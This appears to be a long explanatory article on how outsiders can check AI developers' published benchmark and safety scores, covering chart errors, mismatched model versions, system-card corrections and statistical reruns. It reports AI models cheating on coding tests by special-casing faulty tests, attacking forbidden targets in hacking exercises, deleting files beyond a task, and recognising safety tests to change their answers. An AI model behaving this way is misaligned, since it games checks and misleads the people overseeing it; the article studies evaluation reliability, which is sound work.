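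The corrected chart on OpenAI's website gave GPT-5's deception rate as 16.5%, so anyone with a ruler could have estimated the right figure from the faulty chart. The wrong label tripled the rate and made GPT-5 look slightly worse than o3, when it was much better, so the error was very unlikely to be deliberate. The label also confused at least one reporter. Somatirtha, in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Launch Hit by Chart Controversy, Altman Apologises*, described 50% as a slightly better score than 47.4%, although a lower rate of deception is better.

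Sam Altman called the charts a "mega chart screwup" and said people had been working late and were very tired, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch*. Tiredness could plausibly explain a slip, but it doesn't explain where the 50.0 came from. OpenAI also added a note about the 477 tasks to its corrected SWE-bench chart, and PC Gamer reports that the note led some people to suspect the company of leaving out inconvenient tasks.

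### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 could solve 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. Some outsiders were suspicious of the score, but they couldn't check it because OpenAI hadn't released the model and most of the problems were private. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and commissioned 300 of its problems, and that Epoch AI hadn't been clear enough about this. OpenAI could also see many of the problems and their solutions, so contamination was a real possibility.

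OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3* that Epoch AI published its own results on April 18. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10* that the released model solved only about 10% of the problems.

One possible reason for the gap is that Epoch AI used a newer set of 290 problems, while OpenAI might have used an older set of 180, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. This can't explain the whole gap if the newer set included all the older problems. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers, so the same model would have scored 15.5% (45/290) even if it had failed every new problem. The released o3 solved about 29, or 10%. Luck is not a good explanation either, because the 15-point gap is about four times its standard error.

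OpenAI had tested a different version of o3 from the one it released. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, had also tested o3 before its release. It wrote that the public o3 was "a different model", tuned for chat and products, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. BusinessGhana reports that Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said in a livestream that the company had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use, so its benchmark results might differ from those in the December demonstration.

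OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score, close to the one Epoch AI later measured. The 25% may well have been correct for the system OpenAI tested with a lot of computing power, but it was inflated as a description of the o3 that customers got four months later. The contamination theory remains unproven, and the released model's low score is some evidence against it, since memorised answers would probably have carried over to that version.

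### Llama 4 on the leaderboard and elsewhere

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a second-place score for one of them, Maverick, on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their question. Meta disclosed in its announcement that the score came from an experimental chat version. People who downloaded Maverick got a different version, which placed 32nd when the leaderboard added it.

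Many independent testers also got results on other benchmarks that didn't match Meta's, according to Briefly's *Yann LeCun*. Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle blamed differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. Those differences could explain some of the mismatches, since Epoch AI has seen faults at hosting companies lower scores substantially. But they can't explain the leaderboard result, because by Meta's own description it had entered a different model.

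*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the leaderboard before the Llama 4 release. The researchers couldn't see the variants' final scores, so they ran an experiment to find out how much a company could gain by testing several variants and publishing only the best result. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the leaderboard's operators. The copies got different scores, so a developer that published only the higher one would have reported a better score without improving the model.

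They also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. Nine other models ranked between the two on the leaderboard. One version's score had a 95% margin of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. With errors of that size, the best of 27 equally good and independent variants would gain about 20 points by luck. We can't infer Meta's gain from this, because its variants were probably not equally good and Meta may have chosen among them for other reasons.

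In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, largely confirmed the suspicions. He told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was very upset and lost confidence in everyone involved.

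LeCun's statement mainly added a claim about Meta's intent. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* points out that the use of different models came to light almost immediately after the release. Outsiders could show that Meta had used a special version on the leaderboard, but it took someone from the company to say that the aim was to improve the results. His statement has limits as evidence, because he was leaving after a falling-out over the company's direction, he worked in a separate research lab, and his quoted remarks don't identify which scores came from which model.

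### A probable false alarm about Kimi K2

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of more than 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. MindStudio's *What Is the Humanities Last Exam Benchmark?* accuses the Chinese developer Moonshot of inflating its Kimi K2 model's score on the exam by 21 points. According to MindStudio, which sells software for building AI agents, Moonshot reported about 50%, while independent testers got 29.4%.

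When Kimi K2 Thinking came out, *Moonshot AI shows open source models keep improving* (Praas and Sánchez, 2025) noted that Moonshot had reported its own scores on this exam. But a model can take the exam with or without tools such as web search, and tools raise scores considerably. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ran K2 Thinking without tools and got 22.3%, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models*.

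That result doesn't match MindStudio's 29.4% either. With 2,500 questions, each score has a standard error of less than one point, so a seven-point gap between two runs of the same model in the same setup would be very unlikely. MindStudio's figure probably belongs to another version. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, fits much better. Moonshot reported that it scored 30.1% without tools and 50.2% with them.

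If MindStudio's figures are for K2.5, the independent run came within a point of Moonshot's score for the same setup. In that case, the tools explain the 21-point gap, and Moonshot had already published its scores with and without them. Someone who compared the independent result with only the higher score could accuse Moonshot of fraud over an accurate report. The gap between o3's two scores looked similar at first, but in that case the model had changed.

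### Corrections in system cards

Web search can inflate scores, because a model may find a test's answers online. In February 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%, after better software for detecting cheating flagged three more answers. In March it lowered scores on BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web.

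Readers can check the revised scores using the changelogs in Anthropic's cards. Opus 4.6 lost three correct answers on BrowseComp, and its score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. That matches the expected drop, since three of the benchmark's 1,266 questions is 0.24%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost nine, and its score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%, which also matches.

Anthropic also tested Sonnet 4.6 as a team of several agents. The software flagged 11 of the team's answers. When Anthropic reran those questions with the leaked answers blocked, the team still got five right. Losing the other six should have lowered its score from 82.62% to 82.15%, but Anthropic reports 82.07%, which is a loss of seven. Someone may have miscounted, or another answer may have changed in the meantime. A difference of one question in 1,266 hardly matters, but readers can find it only because Anthropic published the counts.

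A correction to the card for Claude Opus 4.5 was more serious. In November 2025, Anthropic replaced a chart of the model's scores on the first version of ARC-AGI because it showed results on the public test questions. The card had also wrongly stated that Anthropic trained the model only on the public training questions. Anthropic had mixed those with the public test questions and trained on part of the mixture, so the chart may have included scores on questions from the training data. The new chart uses results that the ARC Prize Foundation measured on questions Anthropic had not trained on. Checking the arithmetic could not have exposed this error, because a score doesn't show whether the model was trained on the questions.

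The largest known correction to a safety score was to a measure of how often models cheat on programming tasks. Anthropic gave its models tasks that it had made impossible, for instance by planting a bug in one of the tests that the code had to pass. A model could report the problem honestly or cheat, for example by writing code that recognises the faulty test and returns the answer it expects. Anthropic ran the tasks with and without an instruction not to cheat. The table shows the share of attempts in which the models cheated, as given in Anthropic's May 2025 card and in the corrected version.

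| Model | No instruction, original | With instruction, original | No instruction, corrected | With instruction, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 47% | 5% | 51% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 10% | 51% | 7% |

With the instruction, Opus 4 had cheated nearly four times as often as Anthropic first reported. Outsiders had no sign of the error. The original card stated that the instruction had reduced cheating more than ninefold for Opus 4 and 4.5-fold for Sonnet 4, which matched the figures in its table. An outsider could have written similar impossible tasks, but a different result might only have meant that the tasks were different.

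Anthropic found the error itself. It published the new figures in August 2025 in a footnote to its *System Card Addendum* (2025), which covers Claude Opus 4.1, and corrected the original card in September. In a footnote in both documents, Anthropic explains that the smaller changes, in the figures without the instruction, came from a larger sample, but it doesn't explain what had gone wrong with the other figures.

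Anthropic's correction created an inconsistency in the card that readers can find. The text still says that the instruction reduced Opus 4's cheating more than ninefold and that Opus 4 did best with it, but the new figures imply a 2.7-fold reduction for Opus 4 and a 7.3-fold reduction for Sonnet 4, which now does best. The text also still suggests that Opus 4 may be easier to steer away from cheating than Sonnet 4, while the corrected results suggest the opposite.

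The addendum has a similar problem. According to a caption, Sonnet 4 cheated least in every category, but the table above it gives 13% for Sonnet 4 and 10% for Opus 4.1 in one of the training environments. Either the caption or a figure must be wrong. The error seems to be in the caption, because Anthropic also writes that Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 had the same average rate of cheating, and the six figures for each model do average 18.2%. They wouldn't if Opus 4.1's 10% were really above 13%.

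Anthropic also used the addendum to correct the scores shown in the Claude 4 card for two of the five criteria in a test of whether a model can evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to block dangerous orders. Anthropic didn't say in the note how far off the original scores were, so readers would have to compare the charts in the two documents to find out.

Some corrections change only the description of a test. In June 2026, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in one section of its card for Claude Opus 4.8. The score stayed the same, but anyone who tried to reproduce it with the stated limit would have allowed the model fewer tokens than Anthropic did, and might have wrongly concluded that the score was inflated.

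Other changes hardly matter. Anthropic revised its Claude Sonnet 4.5 card to correct the first author's name in a citation. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) recorded changes to 251 sentences in another card in July 2026, many of them to spacing, punctuation and page numbers. Software can show an outsider what changed, but someone still has to read the changes to find those that affect a result.

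Anthropic appears often here partly because its cards include dated changelogs, which make its mistakes easy to count. Its frequent appearance isn't evidence that it makes more mistakes than other developers. OpenAI has also corrected published results, including Astra's HealthBench scores. A developer that replaced its documents without noting the changes would seem to have made fewer mistakes than either company.

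### Which clues exposed the errors

The table sorts the main cases by the clue that exposed the problem. Some cases had more than one.

| Clue | Case | Safety score? | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between published figures | GPT-5's deception chart | Yes | Viewers of the launch |
| Changed denominator | GPT-5 on 477 coding tasks | No | Readers, from OpenAI's own note |
| Different model | Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena | No | Readers, from Meta's own description |
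| Different setup | Kimi K2 on Humanity's Last Exam | No | Independent testers, but probably a false alarm |
| Independent run | o3 on FrontierMath | No | Epoch AI |
| Insider | Llama 4 on other benchmarks | No | Yann LeCun, after testers had raised doubts |
| Developer's own checks | Cheating rates and DNA screening scores in the Claude 4 card | Yes | Anthropic |
| Developer's own checks | BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam | No | Anthropic |

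Outsiders found only one of the wrong safety scores in the table, and that one made the model look worse than it was. They missed the cheating rate that made Opus 4 look much safer than it was. With so few cases this could be chance, but outsiders also had less access to the cheating test. Anthropic wrote and ran it, and outsiders saw only the percentages, whereas FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena are run by other organisations, which could test the released models themselves. Regulators can go further, as Texas did before its settlement with Pieces Technologies, a medical AI company, over the error rates the company advertised.

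We can't estimate from these cases how many wrong scores remain undetected. People check famous models and surprising results more often than routine ones, and they rarely publish checks that find nothing, so we don't know how many scores have been checked or what share of them were wrong.

Two teams could estimate how many errors remain undetected by independently checking the same set of system cards. Suppose the first team found ten errors and the second found eight, including four of the first team's ten, or 40%. If the second team also found 40% of all the errors, the total would be 8/0.4, or 20. Together the teams would have found 14, leaving about six undetected.

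The estimate would be too low if both teams found the same easy errors, such as typos and mismatched charts, and missed the same hard ones. Even many teams reading the card would not find an error like the one in Opus 4's cheating rate, because the published figures were consistent with one another.

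## Running the tests again

An outsider who has the model and the test can check a score by running the test again. This can expose errors that checking the arithmetic would miss, such as a faulty grader that produced consistent numbers. But the second score also depends partly on chance and may contain its own mistakes. The outsider has to consider differences in setup, and then chance, before blaming the developer for a gap between the two scores.

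### Matching the setup

An outsider's rerun has to match the developer's test in model version, test items, prompts and tools, number of attempts, and grader. A different version alone can cause a large gap in scores, as it probably did when o3 scored much lower on FrontierMath after its release.

A rerun can use different test items from the original even when both follow the same instructions. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a rerun of three models on 14 public benchmarks that compared each answer with the official records. On one benchmark, the same instructions had selected different items. On another, one model's official answers were empty and had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers and a low score above zero. Someone with only the average scores would have seen a gap but not its cause.

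Small choices in the software can change scores a lot. *dQwen3.5* (2026) compares published scores with reruns in 18 cases. The median difference was about two points, but two coding scores differed by about 13 because the original scripts generated or cleaned up the answers differently. Dream-7B's score fell from 57.9% to 44.5%. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores on nominally identical evaluations can differ by as much as 20 points.

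Even a simple multiple-choice test has no standard setup. Epoch AI compared four public programs for running GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and found four different prompts. OpenAI published two of the programs, and even those two had different default settings for randomness in the answers.

Language-model graders add variation of their own. LiveMCPBench tests whether a model can use software tools to complete 95 tasks, and its grader writes new criteria for each task on every run. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports scores from 57.9% to 76.8% across 23 runs with an identical setup. The standard deviation was 5.4 points, so two runs would typically differ by 7.6 points (5.4 × √2). A developer and an auditor could therefore honestly publish different scores.

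### Whether chance could explain the gap

Suppose a developer reports 158 correct answers out of 198 (79.8%) and an independent tester gets 148 (74.7%), a gap of about five points. The usual test for a difference between two proportions divides the gap by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions, and p is the share of correct answers in both runs combined, 306/396, or 77.3%. The standard error is 4.2 points and z is 1.2. If the true scores were equal, a gap at least this large would occur about 23% of the time, so the five-point difference could easily be due to chance. The probability would fall below 5% only if the tester's run had at least 17 fewer correct answers than the developer's, a gap of 8.6 points.

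This doesn't show that the developer's score is right, because 198 questions are too few to detect a moderate difference. Each side would need about 1,100 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point gap.

The formula also overstates the role of luck when both sides use the same questions, as they usually do. An outsider with question-by-question results from both runs can look only at the questions on which the runs disagree. The fewer there are, the harder it is to attribute a given gap in scores to luck. If the developer's run scored ten questions higher and the runs disagreed on 18, with the developer's right on 14 and the tester's on four, luck alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If they disagreed on 50 and split 30 to 20, the gap would still be ten questions, but the chance would be about 20%.

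Gaps of this size occur even when the model stays the same. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and randomness settings, the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. It saw a similar spread when it repeated the test without changing the setup. According to Epoch AI, testers usually average between eight and 32 runs of this benchmark.

### How well developers' scores hold up

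Epoch AI also checked whether developers exaggerate their GPQA Diamond scores. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested and compared its own score with the published one.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
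| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant, including the one for Llama 4 Maverick, although Meta's former chief AI scientist has said that some Llama 4 results were fudged. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

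Epoch AI's test was unlikely to detect a small exaggeration. It divides the gap between the developer's score and Epoch AI's by Epoch AI's standard error alone, so a gap had to reach roughly four to six points to count as significant. This standard error leaves out the random variation in the developer's own score, which makes the test flag gaps too readily. It also includes variation from the choice of questions, which makes the test flag gaps less readily than it should, because both scores came from the same questions.

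The eight gaps are more informative together. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers published themselves, six are higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven average 1.1 points higher. If every gap were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence of exaggeration. Even if the developers' scores were as noisy as Epoch AI's, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap would run from about −1.7 to 4.0 points. That makes an average exaggeration of five points unlikely, at least for these models on this benchmark.

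Agreement between two runs also can't rule out contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers will score equally well whoever runs the test. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called that benchmark increasingly contaminated. Independent testers who matched a developer's score on it could have reproduced the same inflated result.

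SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) covers more benchmarks and found a larger gap. It compares developers' scores with independent scores for the same models, using 194 pairs across 15 benchmarks. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6), and the gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies. The author, Sam Donahue, is a fellow in SPAR, an AI safety research programme.

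If the pairs were independent, that interval would imply that the gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. With so much scatter, the average is a poor guide to any single score. Donahue also reports that the gaps are skewed, with more large ones in the developers' favour, and a few mismatched setups could raise the average. Many pairs share a model or a benchmark, so they are not really independent, and the true interval is probably wider.

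Donahue took most of the independent scores from Artificial Analysis and most of the developers' scores from a website that collects them, then used language models to match the names. SPAR's *How We Built This* lists the checks for each pair, but the match between test setups was sometimes uncertain. The project's own audit found 27 problems with its methods, including bias in its choice of model variants. Its web pages also conflict. One gives a p-value of 0.29 for the comparison between countries, while Donahue (2026), in *About This Project*, gives 0.13. The methodology page describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which is supposed to be 5.0. The direction of the result is plausible, but the five-point figure is too uncertain to use to correct other scores.

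Most scores have no second result to compare them with. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of those differences must come from chance or test setup, so the 51.9% figure is not an error rate.

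### Choosing the prompt and dropping answers

A score that is easy to reproduce can still be unrepresentative. Embedding models turn text into lists of numbers for purposes such as search. They take a short instruction, and the usual benchmarks score each model with only one. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) generated about 40 reasonable instructions for each of 11 tasks, tested six embedding models with them, and compared the scores with the published ones.

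Most of the models had published scores above the median. The standard deviation across instructions was usually 2–6% of the average score, but 30–45% for some combinations of model and task. One model moved from fifth place to third when its best instruction was chosen for each task. Someone who could choose the best instructions for one model and the worst for the others could put any of the six models first.

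Some published scores were far below the median, so developers had not consistently chosen flattering instructions. A score above the median can also be fair. If a developer trained its model with a particular instruction and tells customers to use it, that instruction gives a better estimate of the performance those customers will get than 40 instructions written by other language models. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen note that a developer may report whatever worked best during development without meaning to mislead anyone.

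*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, found much larger effects. It tested ten models on eight benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total. In one task, the model must identify the type of weakness behind a software flaw, and the scoring program leaves out answers it can't read. Google's Gemma 4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct, so the program gave it 100%. If the unreadable answers count as failures, the score is 0.2%.

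Neither figure is a good estimate of the model's ability. By the same calculation as the rule of three, two correct answers out of two are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 22%, if the questions with readable answers were typical. Gemma 4 scored 70.9% with prompts and answer extraction that worked for all the models. An outsider who saw only the original 100% could not have guessed this, but would have become suspicious if they had known how many answers were readable.

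Other faults made models look incapable. One benchmark limited answers to five tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but the service hosting GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, and the model scored 0.3% because the scoring program found matching letters in the error messages. Raising the limit to 16 tokens gave 81.4%. On another benchmark, the program stopped each answer at the first line break, while Alibaba's Qwen3.6 was still reasoning. Fixing this raised its score by 85.9 points. Developers use hacking tests to judge whether a model is dangerous, so a fault like either of these could make a dangerous model look safe.

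Following the documentation wouldn't have prevented all of this. For one benchmark, the paper specifies sampling answers at random, but the released program always uses the most likely answer. Switching between the two changed one model's score by 40 points. Berriche and colleagues examined 72 settings and could not reproduce 44 of them from the documentation alone.

These findings are compatible with Epoch AI's because the studies measured different things. Epoch AI compared large companies' scores for their best models on a simple test that many people run. The test's faults are mostly known, and modern models are not very sensitive to its prompt. Donahue covered more benchmarks and couldn't always establish that the setups matched, so his average includes both exaggeration and ordinary differences in method. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen asked how a score compares with those from other prompts.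 A developer's score can be reproducible with the original prompt even if most other prompts give lower scores. Berriche and colleagues mainly found faults in software that benchmark authors had released. Those faults would produce wrong scores for any developer or auditor who used the software without checking the answers.

The cybersecurity audit may be the best guide of the four for safety scores. Many safety tests involve agents, unusual answer formats and graders with debatable rules, and few outsiders have run them often enough to find their faults.

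### Outside tests of safety

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, distinguishes between outside assessments that confirm a developer's results, those that add an independent method, and those that supply expertise the developer lacks. Only the first kind checks a published figure directly. This is easiest when a developer reports a released model's score on a public benchmark, as OpenAI has done with SWE-bench Verified. Most outside safety tests use their own items, so at best they measure something similar to what the developer measured.

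In a 2025 cross-evaluation, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. A competitor has less reason than the developer to overlook bad behaviour, and each company could compare the other's models with its own. But because each used its own tests, the results mostly could not confirm or contradict the scores in the other's system cards.

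Government institutes also write many of their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute designs evaluations of dangerous capabilities and has tested some models before release. In July 2026, it published the rates at which five models cheated in its hacking tests, for example by searching the web for answers or attacking systems outside the exercise. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each model had 475 runs. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

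All five figures pass the GRIM test. Five arbitrary percentages would all pass only about one time in 40. If the runs were independent, a gap as large as the one between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview would occur by chance about one time in 500. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance. But the runs probably share tasks, so even the larger gap is less certain than this calculation suggests.

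OpenAI's honeypot test also measures cheating in hacking exercises, and GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target 55.4% of the time. The institute's rate for the same model is less than a quarter of that, but the two rates don't contradict each other because the tests were different. OpenAI chose very hard exercises and planted a tempting shortcut, while the institute counted any banned shortcut in tests of hacking ability. To confirm OpenAI's figure, the institute would need the same exercises, planted services and effort setting.

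The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, covers more models. It launched on December 1, 2026 with 17 benchmarks that Gray Swan's researchers wrote and whose items the company keeps private. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks, such as freeing up storage space without deleting files that other people need. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

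Gray Swan runs each variant of the test's 25 scenarios five times. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is about as much uncertainty as 140 independent runs would give. The results are precise enough to separate the best models from the worst, but not to establish whether Astra's 0.8% is really better than the 1.1% of its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol.

Astra's low rate is only weak support for the 0% that OpenAI reported on its honeypot test, because OpenAI's figure is for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and an agent that respects the limits of a hacking exercise might still delete a colleague's files. The tracker is more useful for checking the direction of a claimed change. Its cheating rate is 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 14.1% for Claude Opus 5. If Anthropic had claimed a large improvement between those two models, this drop would support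 the claim without confirming any particular number.

Even two tests of the same safeguard can produce rates that can't be compared if attempts are counted differently. Gray Swan reports a 2.9% chance that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons gets past Astra's safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 15 succeeds would be about 36%. OpenAI reports this second kind of rate for prompt injection.

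Independent testers can have conflicts of interest too. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. Its test items are private, so outsiders can't rerun its tests, just as they can't rerun OpenAI's.

### Which model the interface serves

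A rerun checks the right model only if the company's interface still serves the version the developer evaluated. A hosting company may compress the model to save computing power (quantisation), or the developer may replace the model but keep its name. Settings may also fail to reach the model correctly. When Epoch AI requested gpt-oss from Amazon's service through an intermediary, the effort level did not arrive correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels.

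Benchmark scores detect such changes poorly. If compression lowered a score from 80% to 78%, an outsider would need about 6,500 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop. The wording of the answers contains more information than whether they are right. For short answers, the outsider can send the same prompt many times to the interface and to a trusted copy of the model, then use the test for two proportions to compare how often each gives a particular answer. If the trusted copy answers "7" to a request for a random digit in 60 of 100 tries and the interface does so in 40 of 100, z is 2.8, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time.

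Longer answers rarely repeat exactly, so the comparison needs a measure of similarity, such as the share of words that two answers have in common. One method works as follows:

1. Collect answers to the same prompts from the trusted copy and from the interface, with the same settings.
2. Calculate the average similarity between answers from the same source, and subtract the average similarity between answers from different sources.
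3. Shuffle the labels for the source among the answers to each prompt, and calculate the difference again. Repeat this 999 times.
4. Count how many shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one. Add 1 to that count and divide by 1,000 to get the p-value.

If both sources serve the same model, the labels are arbitrary, and the real difference should be typical of those produced by shuffling the labels. If only nine shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 1%.

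Getting a trusted copy of the model is the hard part. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run an open-weight model, but only the developer has the reference version of a closed one. Epoch AI notes that methods for detecting quantisation and deployment bugs need a correct local installation, knowledge of the host's software and control over settings that not all hosts offer. An auditor who tests a closed model before release could save its answers to secret prompts and later compare them with the public version's answers.

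A significant difference doesn't mean that the model is less safe, or even that it is a different model, because new standing instructions would also change the answers, and different hardware might. A tester would still have to rerun the safety test to learn whether the change matters. If the two sets of answers look alike, the comparison may still have missed a rare difference, such as one that affects only requests about weapons.

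### What a rerun can't reach

Developers keep most of their safety test items private, so outsiders can't repeat the tests behind many of the figures in a system card. They can write similar items, but if their score differs from the developer's, the different items may be the reason. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies hand their internal tests to independent organisations, which would run them on many models and keep the questions secret. This would allow direct comparisons between models without helping attackers. The organisations would each need funding from several sources so that no company could threaten their survival over a bad result.

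OpenAI also asks some outsiders to review its methods rather than run tests themselves. Such a reviewer can find a bad argument or a missing control, as the research group METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, but won't necessarily produce a second score.

Some published scores come from versions of a model that are never released. To measure the worst a model could do, developers often test it without the training or filters that make it refuse. If such a version answers 60% of questions about dangerous viruses correctly and the public version refuses most of them, an outsider who gets a score of 10% on the public version can't use it to check the 60%. Hired testers sometimes get access to the right version. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI gave outside evaluators early versions and final candidates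 of GPT-5, and at least one had access to a model without refusal training. Once GPT-5 was out, evaluators could publish without the company's approval, but only if they had run their tests independently on the released version, which excludes results from the unreleased versions that others would find hardest to reproduce.

Time and money limit reruns further. IBM Research reports an estimate that reproducing the results in one public database would cost up to $370,000, excluding repeated runs and the expensive tests of agents. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators struggling with rising computing costs and the pace of new models. A developer may replace a model before an outsider has finished repeating a difficult test on it.

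A perfect rerun can also repeat a wrong result if the model recognises the test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, found several Chinese models that could tell when they were being evaluated and changed their responses. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the laboratory's measure of this awareness.

If a model helps with 10% of harmful requests from real users, but recognises 60% of test requests as artificial and always refuses those, it will help with only 4% of test requests. An outsider who reruns the test will get the same score as the developer, and both scores will be less than half the real rate.

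An outsider can look for this by rewriting the test requests to resemble ordinary conversations. If the model helped with 12 of 300 original requests and 30 of 300 rewritten ones, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. But the model might also help more because rewriting made some requests seem less harmful. To check for this, the tester could have people rate the harmfulness of both versions without knowing which is which, and compare only the pairs that get the same rating.

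## What reports leave out and what that hides

Outsiders who can't rerun a safety test have to rely on the developer's account of it. If that account omits the number of prompts, they can't do most of the arithmetic checks. Researchers have tried to count how often reports omit such details.

### How much developers disclose

Reuel and colleagues checked whether each result in their database included the settings needed to repeat it. These were the temperature (which controls how random the answers are), a limit on answer length and, for tests of agents, details such as the surrounding software and the agent's resource limits. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one required setting. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and an outsider. The developers' entries contained almost none of the basic settings,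 while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

The original reports may be better than this, because a database entry can lose details that the developer published. Reuel and colleagues found that the median benchmark has only three of the 28 documentation fields they looked for (10.7%). That finding needs the same caution, because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching documentation card in the project's sources. The median benchmark is almost certainly one without a card, so the low figure partly reflects gaps in the project's own coverage.

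Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, drew a random sample of 40 from 64 eligible reports on open-weight models. Only eight included any evaluation by a third party. Eight reran the competing models under one setup, while 22 copied at least some comparison scores from other reports. The study is mainly about whether new model designs are actually new, so it is better evidence of general reporting habits than of safety reporting. Two language models coded the reports, a third settled their disagreements, and a script confirmed that each supporting quotation existed, but no human has checked the coding. The sample also excludes models whose documentation links to no paper, and those are probably the worst documented.

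Safety claims were the least verifiable kind in Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, a study presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. The study used a three-point scale to grade 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards and 24 reports by HELM, a benchmarking project. Of the safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% were unsubstantiated, compared with 38.1% and 20.1% of all claims.

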